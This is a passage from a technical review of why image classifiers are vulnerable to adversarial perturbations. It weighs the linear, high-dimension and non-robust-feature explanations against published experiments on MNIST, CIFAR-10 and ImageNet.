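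These objections refute the claim that linearity and many inputs are sufficient, but linear classifiers can still have the stronger kind of weakness. Tanay and Griffin's weakly regularised linear classifier, which had fitted the noise in its training set, switched labels after barely visible changes to an image. It differs from their harmless classifier in how steeply its score changes relative to the score's size on ordinary pictures.

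Linearity and steepness are different properties, though researchers still sometimes treat them as the same. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) studies ways to alter images so that networks trained on them learn little of use. It measures a network's linearity by the drop in accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, on the grounds that this attack works better on more linear networks. But a perfectly linear network with gentle slopes would resist the attack, so a large drop can indicate steepness as well as linearity. Adversarial training often makes networks more linear even though it makes them less vulnerable.

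### Counting the bends along a line

A network of ReLU units divides pixel space into regions. Within a region, no unit switches on or off, so the logits are exactly linear, and their slopes change only at the borders between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every such border along a straight line between two images. The algorithm follows the line through the network layer by layer and computes where each unit's input crosses zero, so it can't miss a change in slope the way sampling points along the line could.

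They applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using lines from an image to an altered copy. The fast gradient sign method had produced the copy, and the network labelled it differently from the original. For comparison, they moved the same image equally far in a random direction. Near one picture of a bird, their network had 212.6 linear pieces per unit of distance in the attack direction and 129.5 in the random direction.

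The table gives the number of pieces in the attack direction divided by the number in the random direction, for networks with standard training.

| Images | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 2.02 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that they have falsified the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation, which they define as an image and its adversarial copy lying in the same linear region. Their measurements refute this assumption for these networks, but the 2014 paper doesn't depend on it. That paper describes the logits of its own network as piecewise linear, and the lines it plots have visible bends.

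A unit switches when its input crosses zero. Random changes to the pixels largely cancel inside each unit, while an attack is designed to change the output and probably shifts the inputs of many units further. We would therefore expect more units to switch in the attack direction even if each switch hardly changed the slopes, so the higher count there doesn't show how sharp the bends are.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the explanation needs only roughly constant slopes, so they also compared the slopes at the original image with those in each piece along the line. The average error was more than 250%, and on their poster they call the slopes at the original image a poor predictor of those further along. This error is much stronger evidence than the number of pieces, because it means that the bends add up to a large change.

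The 250% error still doesn't measure how far the attack fell short of the linear prediction. If the error is relative to the original slopes, it would be exactly 250% if every slope grew to 3.5 times its original value, and the attack would then do better than the linear prediction. Slopes could also change greatly in directions in which the attack doesn't move. The average slope along the line determines the total change in the logits, but the published error doesn't isolate it. Sotoudeh and Thakur also selected lines on which the attack had succeeded, so the original slopes had been a good enough guide to change the label in every case.

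The tests didn't cover ImageNet networks. The algorithm took over an hour on large ones, mainly because of layers that the tested networks lacked. So we don't know how many bends lie between an ImageNet photograph and a copy whose pixel values are altered by one or two steps out of 255.

### One step against many

In the ImageNet tests of Kurakin and colleagues, iterative attacks, which recompute the slopes after each of many small steps, did considerably better than one-step attacks at moderate values of ε. This is a problem for the linear account, because recomputing the slopes wouldn't help if a two-class score were exactly linear. In the earlier two-pixel example, the weights are 3 and 4 everywhere, so ten steps of 0.02 lead to the same picture as a single step of 0.2.

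With more than two classes, an iterative attack can do better than a single-step attack even if all the logits are linear. The loss gradient moves the image towards every wrong class in proportion to its current probability, so the first step aims at a mixture of classes. As one wrong class becomes more probable than the others, later steps concentrate on it, which a single-step attack can't do. Some of the advantage of iterative attacks therefore comes from the way the loss combines the logits, and this may matter on ImageNet, where there are 999 wrong classes.

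It probably doesn't account for all of the advantage. In the same tests, raising the ε of the one-step attack from 2 to 32 out of 255 caused few further errors. If the logits were exactly linear, a picture moving in a straight line would never return to the region of its correct label after leaving it, and more pictures would leave as the step grew. A 16-fold increase in the step should therefore have caused many more errors. The slopes at the original photograph must have become a poor guide to the logits somewhere in that range.

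### What approximate linearity can still explain

The slope errors and the ImageNet results rule out exact linearity over long steps. The argument about many small changes can still hold without exact linearity, because it requires only that enough of those changes keep moving the output in the intended direction.

A network can be far from linear and still be vulnerable for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave. Suppose all 150,528 slopes of an ImageNet network have the same size and that, averaged over the path from the original image to the adversarial one, 60% of the inputs push the score in the direction the initial slopes predicted, while 40% push it the other way. The total change is then 20% of the linear prediction. Random noise of the same size per pixel would typically produce a change of only 1/388 of the linear prediction, so the attack changes the score about 78 times as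 much as the noise does.

Other measurements suggest that the slopes at the original image do predict much of a network's vulnerability. If an attack can change each value in the image by at most ε, the linear estimate of how much it can raise the loss is ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks with larger slopes were consistently more vulnerable, and that this estimate closely matched the damage in their experiments. Penalising large slopes during training also helped against iterative attacks, which don't rely only on the slopes at the original image.

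These results don't directly contradict the error of more than 250%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues averaged the damage over many images, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur compared whole lists of slopes along individual lines. Slopes can change a lot from one piece to the next without making the average damage hard to predict. The penalty's success also isn't specific evidence for linearity, because gentler slopes around an image should make any network harder to attack, whether its logits are straight or curved.

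The linear argument is therefore best seen as an explanation of how changes too small to see can move a score so far. It doesn't explain why training leaves the slopes so steep compared with the scores of ordinary pictures. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer two clues. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum sometimes improved test accuracy but made the networks much less robust, and the last few points of accuracy required considerably larger slopes. Slope sizes also differed strikingly between training and test images, so they suggested that away from the training images, networks may fall back towards the slopes of their random starting weights. This resembles the mechanism that Melamed and colleagues proved for data confined to a subspace, where training never changes part of the weights.

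## High dimension as the cause

In the linear account, the number of inputs matters because small changes add up across them. Another account attributes adversarial images to high dimension itself. In a space with enough dimensions, almost every point lies close to any reasonably large set, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure. A region of wrong labels could therefore be near almost every picture, whatever the network's slopes are. If the effect applied to photographs, no training method could remove adversarial images.

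### Why almost everything is close to a large set

On an ordinary ball of radius 1, a hemisphere covers half the surface, and a strip 0.05 wide along its edge adds another 2.5% of the surface. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a hemisphere and a strip of the same width together cover more than 98% of the surface, according to a bound that *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses for its results.

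The squares of the 3,072 coordinates of a point on the unit sphere must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018. For any axis we choose, nearly all points are therefore within a few hundredths of the equator perpendicular to it, which is the edge of the hemisphere centered on that axis.

For any space, the concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of the probability that can lie further than ε from a set holding at least half of it. Measure is concentrated if α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows. On a sphere, the hemisphere is the worst case, because any other set covering half of the surface has at least as much of the surface within ε of it. Guarantees based on this fact hold for class regions of any shape, and therefore for any classifier.

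### Two spheres and a very rare error

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on artificial data. One class was a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other was a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, with points spread evenly over each. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere.

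An attack still found mistakes by moving points along their own sphere, which kept the correct label the same, until the network misclassified them. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The outer sphere is only 0.3 away, though, so 0.18 isn't tiny for this task.

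Gilmer and colleagues proved that even a small share of errors has to be close to most points. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives 2.33/22.4 = 0.10. The errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole, but a cap holding 1% of the surface reaches to within 0.10 of the equator, where most of the points are. With an error rate of one in 10 million, the limit is still only 0.23.

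They then compared this limit with the distances measured in three designs of network, trained on different amounts of data. The measured distances were all close to the limit, so the errors were about as far away as their frequency allowed. An oddly shaped boundary can't explain why the errors were so close. To move them further away, a network would have to make fewer of them.

A network can also separate the two spheres without any errors. Gilmer and colleagues achieved this by training a simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, on unlimited data. With only a million training points, the ellipsoid bulged too far in or out along most of its 500 axes. These faults nearly always cancelled out, because a random point is spread over all the axes at once. The paper gives two sets of figures, one with 325 wrong axes and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, and the other with 394 and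 10⁻¹¹. At either rate, testing on random points would never reveal the problem. When the researchers started training from a boundary with no errors, the average loss fell further, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

So high dimension alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples, even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for the same data, based on the distances between points.

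The limit doesn't apply to handwritten digits either. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region for MNIST that contained 1% of the digits but had an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so something other than the error rate must have put the boundary that close. Unlike points on a sphere, the digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and an error region can lie far out along a direction in which they vary a lot.

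### A bound for every classifier

The result of Gilmer and colleagues needs a classifier that makes some mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues proved one that also covers perfect classifiers. It makes these assumptions:

- Images are points in the cube of all pictures with values from 0 to 1, and the classifier gives every point in the cube a label, including static.
- The classifier assigns the class in question to at most half of the cube. At most one class can break this rule.
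- The images of the class have a probability density that never exceeds some number U. Images spread evenly over the whole cube would have a density of 1 everywhere.

A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The proof starts with the part of the cube that has other labels, which is at least half of it, and adds every point within ε of that part. The rest of the cube is the safe part of the class region, and its volume is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Since the density is at most U, the share of the class that lies there is at most U times this volume. (The printed theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, but the paper's derivation gives −πε².)

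If U is 1 and ε is 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. The formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions. That number matters only because images get further apart as it grows. In 150,528 dimensions, two random points in the cube are about 158 apart. A change of length 1, spread evenly, moves each pixel value by two-thirds of a step on a 255-step scale, which is too little for anyone to see.

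The guarantee depends heavily on U. At an ε of 1, the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds 145. Suppose that the same eight of the 150,528 values are in the lower half of their range in every image of a class. The class then fits into 1/256 of the cube, so its density must reach at least 256 somewhere, which is too high for any guarantee at this distance. Photographs are far more restricted than that. If they lie exactly on a manifold of lower dimension, U is infinite.

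*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the same objection in another form. Concentration shows that most points in a region are close to its edge, but natural images could all be at its centre.

The guarantee is even weaker for ℓ∞ changes. The formula is the same, but ε has to be well below 1, and at the usual budget of 4/255 the formula guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets come close to this limit, so no proof could give a much stronger guarantee for the cube in general.

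Shafahi and colleagues also separated the effect of dimension from that of the images by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the smallest ℓ2 change that can defeat every possible classifier then grows exactly b-fold. Because the enlarged image has b² times as many pixels, the change per pixel stays the same, so the best achievable robustness doesn't get worse. Tanay and Griffin found much the same for linear classifiers of enlarged digits. Networks with standard training did become easier to fool on the larger digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to training, but adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling.

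CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values, were much easier to attack than digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels. Because the dimensions are almost the same, Shafahi and colleagues conclude that image complexity matters more than dimension. In their terms, CIFAR-10 classes are more spread out and have a smaller U.

### From errors in noise to a nearby boundary

Errors on noisy images are much easier to count than errors on a sphere in 500 dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connects these errors with the adversarial examples that attacks find.

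Suppose we add random noise to a picture, with a standard deviation of σ for each value, and the boundary nearby is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part also has a standard deviation of σ. If the boundary is at distance r, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−r/σ). Solving for r gives

r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(error rate)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance r to the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. In 150,528 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 0.1 × 388 = 39. This noise is plainly visible but causes an error only 1% of the time, while a change 1/167 as long in a well-chosen direction always causes one. The calculation uses the √(d/m) rule for random directions in reverse, inferring the distance from the error rate in noise.

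The formula also shows that the boundary moves away from the images only slowly as a network's error rate falls. To double the distance to 0.47, the network would have to cut its error rate in this noise from 1% to about one in 600,000. A network could therefore make almost no errors in this noise and still have a boundary within half a unit of its images.

The conclusion that the original picture is close to an error depends on the boundary being nearly flat. If the wrong label applied only to pictures more than 38.96 away from the original, the nearest error would be about 39 away instead of 0.23. Noise would still cause errors about 1% of the time, because its length hardly varies and exceeds 38.96 about that often. For error regions of any shape, if 1% of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. This result doesn't cover the original picture,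 so for that we have to rely on the measurements described earlier, in which the boundary looked nearly flat in most directions.

Ford and colleagues found that, for most CIFAR test images, even networks trained on noisy images make many errors when noise is added, so a few difficult images don't account for the error rate. But the formula doesn't explain why the networks make these errors. Gilmer and colleagues say their theorem about spheres reduces the question of adversarial examples to why there is any classification error at all, and the same is true of the formula.

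### Classes that occupy almost no volume

If real classes have an enormous U, the inevitability theorem doesn't apply to them, and robust classifiers may be possible. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes a result of this kind that Pal, Sulam and Vidal published in 2023. A class is localised if nearly all of its images fit into a volume that shrinks exponentially as dimension grows. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

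An example shows why both conditions matter. In one class, every pixel value is between 0 and 0.1, and in the other, every value is between 0.9 and 1. Each class fills 0.1ⁿ of the cube, a negligible fraction. A classifier that averages the pixels and puts its boundary at 0.5 is at least 0.4 × 388 = 155 away from every ImageNet-sized picture in either class. If instead all values in both classes were between 0 and 0.1, and the classes differed only in whether the first value was above or below 0.05, they would be at least as localised, but every picture would be within 0.05 of the other class.

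Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured whether real classes are localised. They used VegSeed (photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes), Food-30 (30 kinds of food) and ResynthDB (AI-generated pictures, labelled by which of ten generators made them). For each class, they found the smallest box that held all its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most and least, and calculated

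λ = −ln(volume) / n

The geometric mean of the box's sides is then e^(−λ). For VegSeed, λ rose from 0.80 for pictures of 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 for 96 × 96, so the mean side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. Over the same range, λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. The volume therefore shrinks faster than exponentially.

For the 96 × 96 pixel VegSeed pictures, this makes U at least about e^80,000. The theorem would then guarantee an adversarial image only within a distance of about 160, which is almost as long as the cube's longest diagonal, 166.

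The volume estimates are rough. A box has zero volume if there are fewer images than dimensions, so the researchers turned the few hundred or few thousand originals in each class into at least 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. Altered copies probably vary less than new photographs would, which would make the boxes too small. Even so, λ would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the guarantee to be useful, since a typical successful attack in their study changed the pixels by a mean square of 0.0001 or less. The researchers could not measure the distance between classes, so they don't know whether Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition holds.

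### The same pictures at higher resolution

The theorems don't cover such classes, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether more dimensions make attacks easier. They shrank each picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side, so n ranged from 12,288 to 480,000 while the content stayed the same. For each dataset and resolution, they trained 16 networks, using each of four designs with standard training, with adversarial training, and with each of two kinds of filter that clean up the input. They then looked for the smallest change that would fool each network on each picture.

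The table gives the typical change per pixel value, in steps out of 255, that was enough to fool the most robust of the 16 networks on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Each figure is the square root of the published mean squared change.

| Pictures | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
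| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Attacks became easier at every step, even though the classes became more localised over the measurable range. On Food-30, the trend held for each of the 16 networks. The trend was strongest on ResynthDB, where a network has to rely on faint traces left by the image generators.

Measured by ℓ2 length, however, the changes on Food-30 grew from about 2.0 at 64 pixels to 5.2 at 400, because they were spread over 39 times as many values. The change per value is the fairer measure because it stays the same when a picture and its perturbation are enlarged together, while the ℓ2 length grows.

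More dimensions did not force this loss of robustness. A classifier for 256-pixel pictures could average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to the 64-pixel network. Averaging reduces the ℓ2 length of any change at least fourfold. If it also produces much the same small pictures as the researchers' method of shrinking them, fooling this classifier on Food-30 would take a change of about 4.5 steps per value, as it does at 64 pixels. The best network that the researchers trained at 256 pixels withstood only 2.4. The averaging classifier would be more robust than that network, but it would lose whatever accuracy the finer detail provides. The experiment therefore measures how extra pixels affect networks trained in the usual ways.

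One of the four designs supports this reading. It uses CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, which resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before analysing it, so the part of the network that does the classifying always receives 150,528 values. On Food-30, the mean squared change that fooled it still fell by 85% between 64 and 400 pixels, which the size of the network's own input can't explain.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the theory to targeted attacks. A single target class may occupy much less than half of the cube, but in high dimensions even a small set has almost everything near it once it is expanded slightly. If every class region fills at least a share V of the cube, the extra length that a targeted attack needs is at most about

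√( ln(1/V) / π )

For 1,000 regions of equal size, that is about 1.5, whatever the number of dimensions. The theorem requires the same bounded density as before and a minimum size for every region. The paper argues that the average region has a volume of one divided by the number of classes, but the smallest region could be much smaller.

In the experiments, the targeted changes were on average 1.5 to 2 times as long as the untargeted ones for the same 90% success rate, and 1.7 to 2.5 times as long for the hardest target class. On Food-30, the average ratio fell from 1.9 at 64 pixels to 1.6 at 400, as the theory predicts. On ResynthDB, it fell and then rose again to 2.0, which the researchers attribute to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations. An attacker therefore needs surprisingly little extra change to the image to choose the wrong label. The theorem doesn't explain this,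 because its assumption of bounded density doesn't usefully apply to these localised classes.

### The dimension of what a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the dimension that matters is that of a network's perceptual manifold for a class, rather than that of pixel space or the data. They define this manifold as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with confidence above a threshold, usually 90%.

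To sample it, they start from random static and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the class's probability, until the confidence reaches the threshold. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy with the participation ratio

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where the λs are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular axes. If the samples vary equally along k axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is k.

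The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. The earlier estimate of 20 came from another method. The ratio was over 130,000 for a standard ImageNet network. CLIP's perceptual manifold was as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like static.

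Salvatore and colleagues suggest that a set with so many dimensions fills so much of pixel space that every picture is close to it. They illustrate this with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in the D-dimensional cube. The average squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points differ by an average square of 1/6 in each dimension. The ellipsoid can't extend into D − d of the dimensions, so each of these contributes its full 1/6. In the others, only the distance by which the point lies outside the ellipsoid counts. For CIFAR-10 pictures, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for a full-dimensional one with radii between 6 and 30. (The formula itself gives only 11 in the second case, probably because it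 treats an uneven ellipsoid as a sphere.)

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. In the measurements of Paiton and colleagues, a perturbation of length 0.25 was nearly always enough, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is almost 30 times farther away than it should be. The model explains why dimension affects distance, but not why adversarial perturbations are invisible.

The evidence better supports the prediction that more robust networks have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested it on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, down to about 250 for the most robust network. As the ratio fell, the distance from random static to the manifold grew. They found the same pattern on ImageNet. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer had ratios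 between 80 and 140 and looked like those animals.

### Does lower dimension cause robustness?

These results are correlations. Nobody trained any of the 18 networks to have a low-dimensional perceptual manifold, so adversarial training could have produced both the robustness and the lower dimension without one causing the other. The correlation is also not always close. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, barely lower than the 3,060 of a network with no robustness.

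The sampling method accounts for part of the result. Each sample starts as static, and a small change is enough to make a standard network confident, so the sample barely changes. A million images of pure static, the number of samples in the study, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 without any network. The study's ratio of 3,060 therefore mainly measures the starting points. The result does show that almost every static image is close to one that the network confidently labels "cat", which is a striking fact about the network. With a robust network, the search has to change the static more, and the samples come to share the patterns that the network responds to, which lowers the ratio. The ratio and the distance from static both reflect how far the search had to go, so we should expect them to be correlated.

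To check how starting from static affected the distances, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the class "truck" from real photographs of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than those from static but closely followed them across the networks. This supports their use of static to measure distance, but it doesn't show what the ratio would be for samples collected in some other way.

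The word "dimension" is also misleading here. Because confidence varies continuously with the pixels, every perceptual manifold strictly has the full 3,072 dimensions, in both robust and standard networks. A low ratio means the set is much longer in some directions than in others. The ellipsoid in the formula has no thickness in D − d directions, so it can't be a literal model of the set.

The 90% threshold makes the perceptual manifold depend on a network's confidence, whereas robust accuracy depends only on its labels. Rescaling the network's logits would leave its labels and boundary unchanged, but it would change the set of pictures above 90% and perhaps that set's participation ratio. The threshold is also well above the usual confidence of robust networks, so their perceptual manifolds exclude many ordinary photographs, while a standard network's manifold includes most of the photographs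 it recognises. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold by its usual confidence. To test the causal claim, researchers would have to lower the ratio directly during training, without adversarial images, and then attack the network.

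## Fragile but predictive features as the cause

High dimension and linearity help explain how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why training makes networks so sensitive to changes that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that this sensitivity helps networks classify ordinary images. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, and a network trained only for accuracy uses them whether or not people can see them. An attacker can reverse such a pattern with a tiny change. On this view, the boundary lies close to ordinary images because a boundary there makes the network more accurate.

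The two-number example of boundary tilting shows how this could happen if the second number, which was pure noise in that example, instead carries a little information. The first number averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second averages 0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the first number mislabels 0.043% of pictures, and its boundary is 1 away from each class average. The most accurate classifier gives the two numbers weights of about 11 and 100. It mislabels 0.025% of pictures, but its boundary is just 0.12 away from each class average. This tilt reduces errors on new pictures too, so it doesn't come from overfitting.

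Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem, with two bell-shaped classes in any number of dimensions. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance, so it can put large weights on directions in which the images hardly vary. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker can do the least damage when the variance is the same in every direction, which is very far from true of photographs.

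### What counts as a non-robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The two classes have the labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over all pictures. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

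E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even when γ is zero. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) calls the left-hand side of the second condition the feature's robust usefulness.

In the two-number example, the second number has a usefulness of 0.71 after scaling. An attacker who can change that number by 0.02 can lower its usefulness to −0.71, so that it indicates the wrong class on average. The same change to the first number lowers its usefulness only from 0.96 to 0.94.

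The definition covers cases that the theory doesn't. In the original tilting example, the classifier gave its two input numbers weights of 1 and 20, and the second number had no predictive value. The classifier's score still counts as a useful feature because its sign is nearly always right, and as a non-robust one because changing the second number by 0.1 reverses that sign. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous for a related reason: every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that differs from it only on inputs outside the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't fully capture what they mean, and rely on an experiment to show that the fragile patterns themselves predict the class.

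### Training on adversarial images with their wrong labels

The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
2. They chose a target class for each training picture. In one version, they drew it at random from all ten classes. In the other, it was always the next class in a fixed order, so the target for every cat was "deer".
3. They ran a 100-step attack to make the network assign the target label, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, a change of that length moves each pixel value by about two steps out of 255.
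4. They labelled each altered picture with its target class. To a person, the result looks like a set of ordinary photographs with wrong labels.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

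| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial pictures, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The network in the last row scored much higher, even though a person would reject every label in its training set. If it had learned from the visible content, it would have called ordinary cats "deer" and scored close to zero. It gave a shifted label like this to only 16.2% of the test pictures.

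A control experiment supports the claim that the perturbations carried the information. When the researchers attacked an adversarially trained network in step 3, the new network labelled only 5.8% of ordinary pictures correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label. It had learned to label cats "deer", as a person would have from the same pictures.

The version with random targets is weaker evidence, because visible features can leak into it. Suppose a feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by only 0.1. With random targets, half of the pictures keep their own class, and their feature values become 1.1 in favour of their label. The other half end up with 0.9 against it. The average is 0.1 in favour, so a network can learn the correct rule from a feature that the attack barely changed. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimates that robust features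 can account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in this version. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they designed the fixed-order version to rule this out. In that version, every picture in the example would have a value of 0.9 against its label, so the new network could learn only the wrong rule from this feature.

The fixed-order result is evidence against overfitting as the general cause of adversarial images. If the perturbations had depended on accidents of the first network's training set, the second network would have learned nothing from them about new pictures. In the tilting example with pure noise, for instance, a classifier trained on the relabelled pictures could do no better than guess. The result is compatible with tilts that improve accuracy.

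Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. For each training picture, they chose another picture at random and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network produced almost the same output for both. They gave the altered picture the training picture's label. Because the starting picture was random, patterns that the network did not use should no longer have predicted the label.

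A network with standard training on these pictures classified 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly, and 48.2% under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Standard training on the original pictures gave 95.3% and 4.5%. When the researchers built the set with a standard network instead of the robust one, the figures were 87.7% and 0.8%. The same training method therefore produced a considerably more robust network when only the data changed, and the method's tendency to produce nearly linear networks can't explain that difference.

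### Adversarial images that teach nothing useful

Nakkiran tried to make adversarial images without useful features. His attack changes an image to lower one network's loss on the target class while lowering ten other networks' loss on the correct class. All eleven were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. He then tested whether the images fooled a newly trained network not used in the attack, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them.

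The table compares his attack with a standard multi-step one. "Transfer" is how often the new network gave the target label. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images gave ordinary test pictures their correct label and how often it gave them the shifted label.

| Attack | Success on its own network | Transfer | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
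| Standard, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the original network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one, and a network trained on them learned only the visible content. So there must have been regions close to the original network's images that it misclassified and other networks did not. Nakkiran calls such weaknesses "bugs", meaning faults of one classifier that don't reflect any property of the data.

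But the images may still contain features. The second part of the attack favors changes that make the other ten networks more confident in the correct class, so it may add fragile features of that class. These would help to hide any features of the target class from other networks. The budgets were also large. The ℓ2 budget was 2.5, five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used, so the experiment doesn't show how many feature-free adversarial images lie within their smaller budget.

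A second example avoids these problems. Nakkiran generated all-black and all-white pictures the size of CIFAR-10 images, added slight noise to each pixel, and gave 10% of the pictures the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these pictures was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel, or about one step out of 255, changed its answer on almost every test picture. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, much as Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier became vulnerable by fitting pictures of pure static.

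Engstrom and colleagues agree that adversarial images can come from such faults and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that fixing the faults would not be enough, because standard attacks also reverse patterns that are useful for classification. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer, since a new network learned nothing useful from the images that didn't transfer.

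They also point out that in their fixed-order experiment, the new network learned more from the fragile features than from the visible ones. That preference didn't hold in Nakkiran's repetition with the standard ℓ∞ attack, where the network gave the shifted label more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The perturbations contained useful information in both experiments, but how much of it a new network learns depends on the attack.

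### Directions that a network uses to classify

By definition, a boundary can be close only in directions the network responds to. According to the feature account, the network responds to them because they help it classify ordinary images.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) provide evidence for this addition. According to Ilyas and colleagues, this work identified input patterns that are meaningless to people but can make a network misclassify images. The network also needs these patterns for ordinary classification. If so, removing its response to them would reduce its accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly connect short distances to the decision boundary with the directions a network uses to distinguish classes.

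This gives a reason for the contrast between random noise and chosen perturbations. Most directions in pixel space don't help to separate the classes, so training does little to make the network respond to them. But the leftover starting weights that Melamed and colleagues studied make a network respond even to directions that carry no information.

### Transfer and the distance between boundaries

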